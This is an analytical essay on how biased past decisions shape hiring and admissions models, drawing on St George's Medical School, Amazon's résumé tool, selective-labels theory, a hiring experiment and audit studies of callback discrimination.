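The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from applicants' surnames and places of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. When an internal review found the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

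In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the difference they made. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19, which meant an interview. When the same applicant was marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. Collier wrote this down more than thirty years later, but the difference of 18 equals the 15 points for the name plus the three for being a woman.

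Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, informed the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination, which published its report on 25 February 1988. According to *St George's Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

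The editorial also says that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The 90–95% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If it is the share of interview decisions on which the program and the panel agreed, even an unbiased program could have reached it. For example, if the panel wrongly refused 60 of 2,000 applicants and gave their interviews to 60 others, a fair program that matched the panel on everyone else would disagree about 120 people, or 6%, and so agree 94% of the time. Franglen's own statement that he had derived the rules on names and birthplaces from past admissions is better evidence.

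A missing feature could in principle have produced the same rules. A foreign name might have been a proxy for poor English, which the form did not record and a medical school could reasonably care about. Lowry and Macpherson reject this explanation because everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of English.

Exam results also suggest that the panel underrated non-Caucasian applicants. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants got in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Clearing is the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places once exam grades are known, so many people who had no offer from the normal round turned out to have the grades. The figures cover only those who eventually got in, and good exam grades don't guarantee a good doctor, but the gap is hard to explain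 if the panel had been judging both groups correctly.

St George's failed to notice the bias because the makeup of its student body suggested it was doing well. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting program is the most famous example of a biased hiring tool, and people usually blame its labels. Most of what is known about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

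An Amazon team in Edinburgh worked on the tool from 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models looked for about 50,000 terms in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models took points off résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and off graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

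Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

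A mostly male archive is not enough to make a model penalize applicants for the word "women's." Goodman (2018), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, found the bias unsurprising because Amazon's engineers were overwhelmingly male and the software selected for résumés like theirs. But suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 900 of the men and 100 of the women. Women would have been hired at the same rate as men, even though nine in ten hires were men, so a model trained to predict hiring would gain nothing from penalizing the word.

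What Amazon trained the models to predict therefore matters a great deal, and Dastin does not report it. If the label was a past hiring decision, the penalty suggests that women had succeeded less often than men whose résumés otherwise looked similar to the model. Biased recruiters could have caused that. If Amazon trained the models to tell its engineers from job-seekers in general, "women's" would lose points simply for being rarer among engineers, as caution gained points at the imaginary bank. No recruiter need have rejected a woman unfairly. (Amazon's later tool did use current staff: Recruiting Headlines' *Will A.I. Replace Human Recruiters?* relays a Vox report on an internal paper from 2021, which describes comparing applicants with well-performing employees.)

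Isley, Gaebler and Goel suggest that a missing feature may instead have been the cause. If Amazon's recruiters correctly preferred people who had run large software systems, fewer of the women who applied had done so, and a list of terms could not capture this experience, then the word "women's" would have stood in for the missing information. The near-random results fit this explanation because they suggest that the models lacked much of the information needed to identify a good engineer. They don't prove it, since bad labels can also produce bad recommendations.

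Someone with access to Amazon's files could test the two explanations by changing one thing at a time and retraining:

| Change | If biased labels caused the penalty | If missing features caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing job-related features and keep the labels | The penalty remains | The penalty shrinks or disappears |
| Keep the features and use labels known to be accurate | The penalty disappears | The penalty remains |

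Neither test is easy to run. The added features must not carry the same bias, as an earlier manager's rating might. If the penalty remains after someone adds features, another feature could still be missing. Accurate labels would have to cover rejected applicants as well as the people Amazon hired, which might mean giving everyone the same programming test and marking it without names. A mixed result is also possible, because the formula adds the two kinds of bias together.

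An easier check would compare past decisions on men and women whose complete files were equally strong, including everything the recruiters saw and the models did not. If recruiters had passed men and women at the same rate, the penalty probably didn't come from the labels. Without that comparison, the penalty on the word "women's" is only weak evidence that Amazon's recruiters had treated applicants unfairly, though it is good evidence that the tool did.

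## Check for cases in which biased decisions do not make a biased model

When a model learns to copy biased recruiters' decisions, it usually gives lower scores to the group they disfavour. If the model instead learns from how well the people those recruiters hired did the job, the same bias can raise that group's scores.

Suppose productivity is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among the applicants in both groups, so each group averages 50. A manager can judge it accurately in an interview. He hires people from group A if they are above 50, but people from group B only if they are above 60. Nobody keeps notes of the interviews, and a model can see only each applicant's group.

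The hires from group A perform at levels from 50 to 100 and average 75, while those from group B perform at levels from 60 to 100 and average 80. A model trained on the hires' performance will therefore predict 75 for every applicant from A and 80 for every one from B, which favours the group that the manager held to a higher standard.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call this bias reversal. It depends on three conditions:

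- The company has selective labels, with outcomes only for the people it selected.
- The decision-maker holds one group to a higher bar.
- The decision-maker had useful information that the data lack, such as an impression from an interview.

The reversal disappears if any one of these conditions is removed. If the company knew the productivity of every applicant, the model would predict 50 for both groups. If the manager had used a bar of 50 for everyone, it would predict 75 for both. And if the data included an exact test of productivity, the model would predict 70 for anyone who scored 70, regardless of group.

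Selective labels are common outside hiring too. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing.

### The theorems

Let Y be productivity, X the recorded features, and S the manager's decision, which is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise. The manager estimates each applicant's productivity from X and from whatever else he noticed. He hires people from group A if the estimate is at least c, and people from group B if it is at least c + τ. The extra τ measures his bias. In the example, c is 50 and τ is 10.

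The reversal theorem concerns a model trained only on the people he hired:

E[Y | X, group B, S = 1] never falls as τ rises

The more biased the manager was against group B, the higher the model's prediction for an applicant from B with a given record. The prediction for group A doesn't change.

To prove this, Rambachan and Roth split the manager's estimate into two parts. One is μ, the average productivity of everyone in the group with the same record. The other is u, the amount by which the manager's extra information puts this applicant above or below that average. He hires an applicant from group B if u is at least c + τ − μ, so the model's prediction is

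μ + (average of u among applicants with u ≥ c + τ − μ)

Raising τ removes the hires with the lowest values of u, so the average of the rest stays the same or goes up. In the example, μ is 50, and the bar of 60 leaves people whose u is between 10 and 50. Their average u is 30, which gives the prediction of 80.

The inheritance theorem concerns a model trained on the decision itself, using all applicants:

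E[S | X, group B] never rises as τ rises

This is the familiar case of inherited bias. Fewer people clear a higher bar, so group B's scores go down.

Rambachan and Roth prove that bias also carries over if the builder keeps all the applicants and enters zero as the outcome of everyone who wasn't selected. For hiring, this assumes that a hire's expected productivity is never negative. The same manager can thus produce three different models:

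| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, among hires only | 75 | 80 |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 50% | 40% |
| Performance, with a zero for everyone not hired | 37.5 | 32 |

Group A's average is 37.5 because half the group averages 75 and the other half counts as 0. In group B, 40% average 80 and 60% count as 0, which gives 32. So even if a tool was trained on sales, an investigator still has to ask how the builder handled people with no sales figures. If a script filled the blank fields with zeros, a model that would have favoured group B will favour group A.

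Rambachan and Roth tried all three versions on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. They used only stops that had led to a search, and withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the models. They then deleted some of the searches to simulate officers with more or less bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted unsearched people as having no contraband, put more African Americans in that half. This confirms that the effect can appear in real data of limited size, although the researchers chose the bias and made sure that the conditions held.

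### Why reversal is not a correction

The two groups in the example are equally productive, so a model that ranks every member of B above every member of A is wrong. If the company had only a few interview places, all of them would go to group B. The prediction is 25 points too high for group A and 30 points too high for group B. More bias in the manager makes the error larger, but here the error helps group B, the group he was biased against.

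The exaggeration can cost a company money. If the manager's bar for group B had been 95, the model would predict 97.5 for every applicant from B, and a company that trusted it would want to hire them all. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, Jin (2022) compared a model trained on hires' outcomes with one that copies the biased decisions, for a firm screening applicants from a disadvantaged group. The first model is more profitable when past prejudice is below a certain level, and the second is more profitable above it.

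The theorem compares the model with one trained on a less biased manager's hires, so it also doesn't imply that group B will score higher than group A. Suppose productivity in group B runs only from 0 to 80, which makes its average 10 points lower than A's. With a bar of 50 for everyone, the model would predict 75 for A and 65 for B. With the manager's bar of 60 for B, it predicts 75 and 70. His bias has raised B's score by five points and halved the gap, but B still has the lower score. An employer who saw only the 75 and the 70 might conclude that the tool had copied the manager's bias and lowered B's score.

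Analyzing the hires better cannot recover the true averages, because the people the manager turned down could have had any productivity from 0 to 100. In the original example, the company's records therefore fit any average between 37.5 and 87.5 for group A, and between 32 and 92 for group B. Entering zeros for the people not hired assumes that each average is at the bottom of its range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker saw more than the data contain. Its exact answers require assuming that, among people with the same record, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

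### When the result fails

The most important assumption is that the outcomes are measured without bias. This is doubtful in many companies, because a manager who holds group B to a higher standard in hiring may also rate its members too harshly afterward. In the example, ratings that are five points too low for B's hires would exactly cancel the reversal. If they were ten points too low, the model would predict 75 for A and 70 for B. Reversal is therefore more plausible when the outcome is a count rather than a rating, provided that both groups had the same chance to produce what is counted.

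Whether biased decisions produce a biased model also depends on the kind of bias. Rambachan and Roth assume that the manager sets a higher bar for one group but judges both equally accurately. Suppose instead that he uses the same bar of 50 for everyone but learns nothing from interviews with group B, perhaps because of a language barrier. He expects 50 from each of them and hires some at random. Those hires will average 50, while hires from group A will average 75. The model will then score group B much lower even though the groups are equally productive. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that unequal noise in judgements could change their conclusions, as it does in this example.

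Setting a lower bar for a group has the opposite effect from setting a higher one. If the manager had set the bar for group B at 40, the people hired from B would have averaged 70, and the model would have predicted lower performance for B than for A. So a company that made a special effort to hire from a group could get a tool that scores the group lower, even if the company's performance records are accurate.

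The result also doesn't always hold if the builder removes group membership from the data. In the example, a model that couldn't see the group would predict about 77 for everyone. Real résumés usually reveal the group at least roughly, and if they reveal it perfectly, the theorem applies unchanged. Rambachan and Roth show that when the clues are weaker, the gap between the groups can move in either direction, depending on whether the people who only just missed or cleared the bar look more like A or like B.

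### Tests on real decisions

The theorem has an intuitive counterpart in bail decisions, where a court learns whether defendants misbehave only if a judge releases them before trial. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that a model trained on past releases would not reproduce judges' bias against Black defendants. If judges release only the safest Black defendants, the model will learn that released Black defendants are low-risk.

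The model can still be unfair even if that answer is right about the judges' own bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail in New York City, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random. By extrapolating from the judges who released the most people, they estimated how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

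The difference came from the inputs. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk, and the model added points for such convictions. This is compatible with the reversal theorem, since the gap might have been larger if the judges had been less biased. In hiring, an input such as "years at a leading firm" could disadvantage group B in a similar way if leading firms had rejected good candidates from it.

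*Hiring as Exploration* provides the closest test in hiring, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in business and data analysis. The researchers trained a model on the applicants whom recruiters had chosen to interview, using whether the company then hired them as the label. They estimate that 32% of the model's picks would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. But the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.2%. Any reversal of bias was not enough to prevent this drop.

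This may be because the recruiters had no useful private information. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters had been picking up valuable signs that the data missed, the applicants passed by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones, but they did not. It is plausible that the recruiters had little to add, because they never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the model. The study doesn't meet the condition of unbiased outcomes either, because its label is a decision made after interviews by people who could also have been biased.

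Reversal thus seems unlikely in a tool trained on the results of résumé screening. It is more plausible where managers hired people after long interviews, did not record what they learned, and then measured everyone's work accurately.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

A model may also do better than biased recruiters because the recruiters were inconsistent. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, imagines recruiters who repeatedly choose one of two candidates to interview. The candidate from the group they disfavour is more likely to pass the interview. They usually choose the other one, but occasionally a good mood or a change of recruiter leads to the better choice. These exceptions act as accidental experiments that show how the disfavoured candidates perform.

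Suppose that 60% of group B's candidates would pass the interview and only 30% of group A's, but the recruiters prefer A. Let q be the share of cases in which they choose B anyway. The builder of the model knows only who received an offer, and counts everyone else as a failure, including people whom nobody interviewed. With enough data, the model's estimates will be

group B: q × 0.60

group A: (1 − q) × 0.30

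| How often recruiters chose B | Model's estimate for B | Model's estimate for A | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | Always A |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | Always A |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | Always B |
| 50% of the time | 0.30 | 0.15 | Always B |

The model starts to choose B when q passes one third. At 40%, its choices completely correct the recruiters' mistake. At 20%, it makes matters worse, because the recruiters occasionally gave B's candidates a chance and the model never does. Franglen may have removed some lucky exceptions of this kind when he tried to make admissions at St George's more consistent. His program's close agreement with the panel is also a warning sign under Cowgill's model, which implies that software that reproduces biased decisions almost perfectly has had little inconsistency to learn from.

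Even at 40%, some bias remains in the estimates. Group B's candidates are twice as likely to pass, but the model's estimate for them is only a third higher. The ratio is correct only if q is one half, meaning the recruiters were choosing at random. Companies don't hire recruiters to choose at random, so Cowgill concludes that a model trained on real hiring data may reduce bias but will hardly ever remove it completely.

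The argument is weakest when the groups are equally good, which is the case where many people would most want to use it. In general, the model chooses B only if q is greater than p_A / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two groups' chances of passing. When the groups are equally good, this threshold is one half, so even a slight preference for A leads the model to choose A every time. Recruiters' inconsistency can therefore reveal that they have been rejecting better candidates, but not equally good ones.

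Much of this trouble comes from counting people as failures when nobody interviewed them. If the company had recorded who got an interview, the builder could compare pass rates among the people interviewed. These would be 60% and 30% at any q above zero, as long as the recruiters' lapses were unrelated to candidates' quality. Recording interviews is much easier than persuading recruiters to choose at random, but it would not help if the interviewers were biased. In the example, if they wrongly failed half of the candidates from B who deserved to pass, both pass rates would be 30%.

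### Cowgill's hiring experiment

Cowgill tested such a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, and had counted everyone without an offer as a failure. Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while the other half went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

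Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The automatic interviews raised the share by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. The extra people interviewed were therefore those whom the model liked and the recruiters would have rejected. Comparing the two halves shows how these people did:

- They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters would have chosen.
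- They were 18% more likely to accept an offer.
- Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. A gain of 0.3 would move an average engineer to about the 62nd percentile.

Cowgill reports that the model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges. This doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth, even though the company had coded people without an offer as zeros. Under their theorem, such a model would have been more favourable to a disfavoured group if the recruiters had been less biased. Cowgill instead compared the model with the recruiters, and a model can inherit some of their bias and still be fairer than they are.

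The random draw makes this good evidence that the model found strong applicants whom recruiters had overlooked, but the numbers are small. Thirty percentage points of about 400 people is only 120 extra interviews. Cowgill puts their pass rate at 37% and their acceptance rate at 87%, which would mean roughly 40 extra hires. Lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work, although less open to prejudice than a manager's opinion.

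The idea that inconsistency was the reason has less support. Cowgill states that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently. But in the March 2020 draft, the section on the role of noise is only a heading, and some comparisons still have "X%" in place of a number. The draft also gives the rise in acceptance as 18% in one place and about 15% in another. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the experiment under selected publications or papers under review.

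An employer can measure how inconsistent its recruiters are by giving several of them the same 200 old applications, without showing them one another's verdicts, and counting how often they disagree about applicants from each group. If nearly all of them reject the same people from group B, the employer's past records probably include few applicants from that group whom one recruiter accepted but others would have rejected. A model trained on those records will then have little evidence that the rejections were wrong.

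## Measure bias in past decisions with matched applications

If nearly all of a company's recruiters reject the same people from group B, they may be recognizing weak applications or they may share a prejudice. Collecting more opinions on the same applications won't show which, because real applicants from two groups differ in many ways besides their group. In an audit study, researchers remove those differences by writing the applications themselves. They randomly assign each application a name typical of group A or group B, send the applications to employers, and count the callbacks. Random assignment makes the two sets of applications equally good on average, so if one set gets fewer callbacks and the difference is too large to be luck, the names caused it.

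An audit could have shown whether recruiters wrongly marked down one in five qualified people from group B (world 1) or judged everyone correctly (world 2). Suppose a researcher sends the recruiters 400 applications describing qualified people, 200 with names typical of group A and 200 with names typical of group B. In world 2, all 400 pass. In world 1, all 200 with group A names pass, but only about 160 with group B names do.

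Matched applications reveal bias only if the recruiters react to the group itself. If the bias comes from an irrelevant rule, such as rejecting applicants with gaps in employment, the audit will show no difference, because matched applications have the same gaps under both sets of names.

### Callback gaps at US employers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared distinctively Black names with white names on stronger and weaker résumés. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* reports that the callback rate for white names was 8.5% with weaker résumés and 10.8% with stronger ones. For Black names, the rates were 6.2% and 6.7%, so a better résumé helped those applicants very little.

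Later studies are much larger. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 companies between 2019 and 2021. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. They contacted applicants over 40 about 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones.

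The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) also found no significant gender gap overall in 37 US audits covering 243,202 applications. However, the share of women in an occupation predicted which sex employers preferred. In jobs held mostly by women, white women got more callbacks than white men, but Black women had no such advantage.

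Callback gaps also vary by type of job. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new college graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. White men had a callback rate of about 15%. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women. In management jobs, the gap for Black men was 5.1 points. Hispanic women had no significant gap in these jobs, but every other group had a callback rate 18% to 28% lower than white men's.

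An employer therefore can't take a national average and use it to correct its own archive. It could test its own recruiters by slipping invented applications into their queue, but it would need a lot of them. At the precision that Kline and colleagues achieved, a gap of 2.1 points at one company would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,200 applications. The test would also measure the recruiters who work there now, and other people may have made the decisions in the archive. (Researchers send matched applications to language models as well, but that tests the software and not the people behind the labels.)

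### From an average gap to individual labels

An audit measures an average effect, but training a hiring model requires a label for each person. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Sariola, Button and colleagues tried to derive individual labels from the average effect. They reused an experiment on age that David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button published in 2019.

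That experiment sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in 11 US cities, for jobs in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Compared with the youngest, the middle group had a callback rate 18% lower and the oldest group a rate 35% lower. Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups and left out a small share of the résumés:

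| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,401 | 25,532 |
| Callbacks | 2,505 | 3,587 |
| Callback rate | 18.7% | 14.0% |

If employers had called back older applicants at the same rate as younger ones, the older group would have received about 1,190 more callbacks, or roughly one for every 18 older applicants who got no callback. The experiment can't identify which applicants would have received them, because nobody saw how the same employer would have treated the same résumé with a different age.

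Sariola and colleagues estimate this in three steps:

1. They train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the rest of the résumé. The other inputs, which Sariola and colleagues list in an earlier version of the paper, include the city, the type of job, typing speed, volunteering and whether the applicant speaks Spanish.
2. They give each applicant a "virtual twin" who differs only in age. If the model predicts a 22% chance of a callback for the younger version and 15% for the older one, the estimated effect of being younger is seven points.
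3. They change labels in pairs. A younger applicant whose callback seems to have depended most on age loses it, and an older applicant without a callback gains one. They stop when the two groups have the same callback rate.

Applying this correction to the whole table would move about 410 callbacks from younger to older applicants, giving both groups a 15.6% callback rate. Adding 1,190 callbacks for older applicants would also equalize the rates. We can't tell from the audit which correction is right, because it shows only that employers treated the groups differently. They may have underrated older applicants, overrated younger ones, or both.

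The choice of individual labels is also uncertain. One input, résumé type, already distinguishes young applicants from old ones. A twin whose age changes but whose résumé type stays "young" is not a realistic older applicant, so the model may underestimate the effect of age. Step 3 of the published procedure also picks the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated gain from being younger, although the paper's stated aim is to change the labels that age influenced most. This may be a misprint, but if the program does the same, it gives callbacks to the wrong older applicants.

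### How a biased model can look fair

Sariola and colleagues used the corrected labels to check a common repair, in which the builder randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. The researchers had each model select the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, then compared false positive rates. A false positive is an applicant whom the model selects even though the label is "no callback". If the rate is higher for younger applicants, the model selects a larger share of unsuitable younger applicants than of unsuitable older ones.

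The gap in false positive rates depends heavily on which labels one trusts. In an invented example, 100 younger and 100 older applicants have the label "no callback", and a model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of them. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants missed callbacks only because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of those. With the labels corrected, the false positive rate is 45 out of 120 (37.5%) for younger applicants and 5 out of 80 (6.25%) for older applicants. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model has selected the same people.

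The results on the real data were similar. The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points, for models trained after the common repair. A negative number means the model seems to favour older applicants.

| Model and data | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original experiment | −3.1 | 4.2 |
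| Random forest, employers' bias roughly doubled | −3.8 | 13.3 |
| Random forest, Spanish much more common among the young | −8 | 14.5 |
| Neural network, Spanish much more common among the young | −11 | 27 |

In the original experiment, the gap on corrected labels was 9.5 points for the neural network, more than twice the random forest's 4.2. The paper's headline figure of about 10% comes from the neural network result.

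When the random forest was also trained on corrected labels, its gap fell by 60%, from 4.2 points to 1.7. But this comparison is biased in the method's favor, because the same procedure corrected both the training labels and the test labels. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of who deserved a callback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who had received a callback and one who had not, the models trained on the unaltered data ranked the first applicant higher less than 60% of the time. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that biased labels can hide a disparity than it gives about the size of the disparity in a commercial tool.

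The rows on Spanish need a different interpretation. In the original experiment, speaking Spanish was equally common at all ages and made callbacks more likely. The researchers discarded résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke it, to imitate the uneven mix in a company's archive. A model then seemed to discriminate against younger applicants, but the corrected labels showed that it discriminated against older ones.

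But the correction continues until callback rates are equal, which is right only if the groups are equally qualified. If Spanish is useful in the job, the younger applicants in the altered data are better qualified on average, and fair employers would call more of them back. Part of the 14.5 or 27 points could then be a real difference that the correction treated as bias. A company that used this procedure on its own archive without knowing whether its groups were equally qualified would run the same risk.

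### The problem of unequal variance

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that an audit can find discrimination where there is none, even if the applications are perfectly matched. This can happen because employers care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show, and those qualities may vary more in one group than in the other even if the average is the same in both.

Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose total quality, visible plus hidden, seems to be above a fixed bar. The résumés in the audit are one unit below the bar, so an applicant needs at least one unit of hidden quality to clear it. Hidden quality averages zero in both groups and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. About 15.9% of group A clear the bar, but only 10.6% of group B, because fewer people in B are far above average. The audit shows a gap of about five points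 even though the employer used the same bar for everyone. If the résumés were one unit above the bar, the rates would be 84.1% and 89.4%, and the employer would seem to favour group B.

In 2012 Neumark proposed a way to separate the two explanations. He writes the chance of a callback as

Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ)

Here x is the quality of the résumé, β is how much it matters, c is the bar, and σ is the standard deviation of hidden quality. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the bell curve. The term γ is the penalty the employer applies to group B, and is zero for group A. If all the résumés in an audit are of the same quality, the audit can't distinguish a penalty from a difference in σ between the groups. Varying the quality makes this possible, because σ also determines how strongly callbacks respond to a better résumé.

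Suppose the researcher in the example also sends résumés that are half a unit better. Callbacks rise from 15.9% to 30.9% in group A and from 10.6% to 26.6% in group B. On the bell curve, group A moves from 1 standard deviation below the bar to 0.5 below, a change of 0.5. Group B moves from 1.25 below to 0.625 below, a change of 0.625. Group B's spread is therefore 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 times group A's. Group B's original distance from the bar was 1.25 of its own standard deviations, which equals 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 of group A's. Group A started at the same distance, so the penalty is zero.

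The method assumes that hidden quality follows a bell curve and that a given qualification raises the employer's estimate of an applicant equally in both groups. An employer who gives Black applicants less credit for the same degree would violate the second assumption. If the résumés vary in several qualifications, the researcher can partly check that assumption, because each qualification should give the same ratio between the groups.

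In the 2004 experiment, better résumés helped Black applicants less than white ones. Under Neumark's assumptions, this suggests that employers thought the qualities a résumé doesn't show varied more among Black applicants. If the résumés were also below employers' usual standard, this greater variation would have raised callbacks for Black applicants, and the true penalty would be larger than the measured gap. But better résumés would also have helped Black applicants less if employers simply discounted their achievements.

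Braun and colleagues found that the value of a qualification also depends on the job. They randomly gave some applicants a sales internship or skills in programming and data analysis. In jobs that employers can screen by fixed criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about four percentage points, enough to close it. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, the credentials didn't narrow the gap.

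### Invented applicants and first-round decisions

Even a perfect estimate of the penalty would not show how far the labels depart from true quality. In the example with unequal variance, the employer who called back fewer people from group B was right that fewer of them would meet the required standard. That employer used group membership as a clue to hidden qualities, which economists call statistical discrimination. Kline and colleagues count any difference in treatment as discrimination, whatever the employer's reason, which makes sense if the question is whether race affected the decision. Investigating label bias also requires knowing how the applicants would have performed, which these studies can't observe because the applicants are invented.

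Matching can be difficult. Neumark notes that if researchers give a 60-year-old the same short work history as a 30-year-old, employers may wonder what the older person has been doing, but if they give the older person a longer history, the applications no longer match. Employers may also spot the test. To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues sent each advertisement four applications, no more than one a day, each naming a different university. They cite evidence that detection tends to reduce measured discrimination.

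Callbacks are only the first stage of hiring. A missed callback deprives an applicant of a job only if the interview would have led to an offer, so a callback gap can overstate the effect on employment. It can also understate the effect, because interviewers may add more bias. Braun and colleagues cite a study in which the gap between majority and minority applicants was larger in job offers than in callbacks. So if a company's labels record hires, an audit of callbacks may not measure all the bias in those labels.

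### Comparing graders of the same interviews

Interviews are harder to match than written applications because a candidate's face, voice and answers are hard to vary separately. An employer can instead have several people grade the same recorded interview. They all see the same candidate, so differences between their scores must come from the graders.

In a 2022 Brookings working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues tried this with 100 interviews of Indian job-seekers. The interviews came from Aspiring Minds, a vendor of automated interview scoring that employed two of the paper's five authors. The graders were 926 people in the United States and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each read, listened to or watched three randomly chosen interviews and rated from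 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire the candidate. They also answered questionnaires about their own habits and beliefs.

The analysis of the audio and video ratings showed that graders' personalities, which have nothing to do with how well a candidate would do the job, affected the scores they gave. In both countries, graders who said they trusted their feelings or always looked for the best possible option gave higher ratings. In the United States, more patriotic graders gave these Indian candidates lower ratings.

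A grader who is equally generous to everyone can still create a gap between groups if she interviews a larger share of one group's candidates. Suppose she scores everybody a point higher than another grader does, and the two split the interviews so that she sees 60% of group A's candidates but only 40% of group B's. Her generosity will raise group A's average by 0.2 points relative to group B's. The company can prevent this by assigning interviews at random. If it recorded who graded whom, it can also correct the scores afterwards by subtracting each grader's usual generosity.

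Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that the vendor's software corrected several of these human biases, because traits that raised the human rating lowered the difference between the software's score and the human rating, and traits that lowered the rating raised the difference. But the software gives an interview the same score whoever the human grader is, so subtracting the human rating from that score automatically reverses the effect of any trait, even if the software is badly biased. The paper also proposes a way to estimate the software's own bias, but it assumes that this bias is the same for every candidate. Such a bias can't cause a gap between groups, so the method would miss any bias that does.

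An employer can look for label bias by checking whether graders disagree more about one group than about the other. If two sets of graders give group A's interviews the same average score, but the first set rates group B's interviews half a point lower than the second does, at least one set is misjudging group B relative to group A, though the scores alone don't show which. This comparison will miss bias against group B that all the graders share equally. Giving some graders only a transcript may help, because a shared reaction to accents or appearance would make group B's scores lower on video than on paper. The same gap might also appear if group B's candidates really did speak less clearly, which could matter in a sales job.

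## Compare the tool's scores with later job performance

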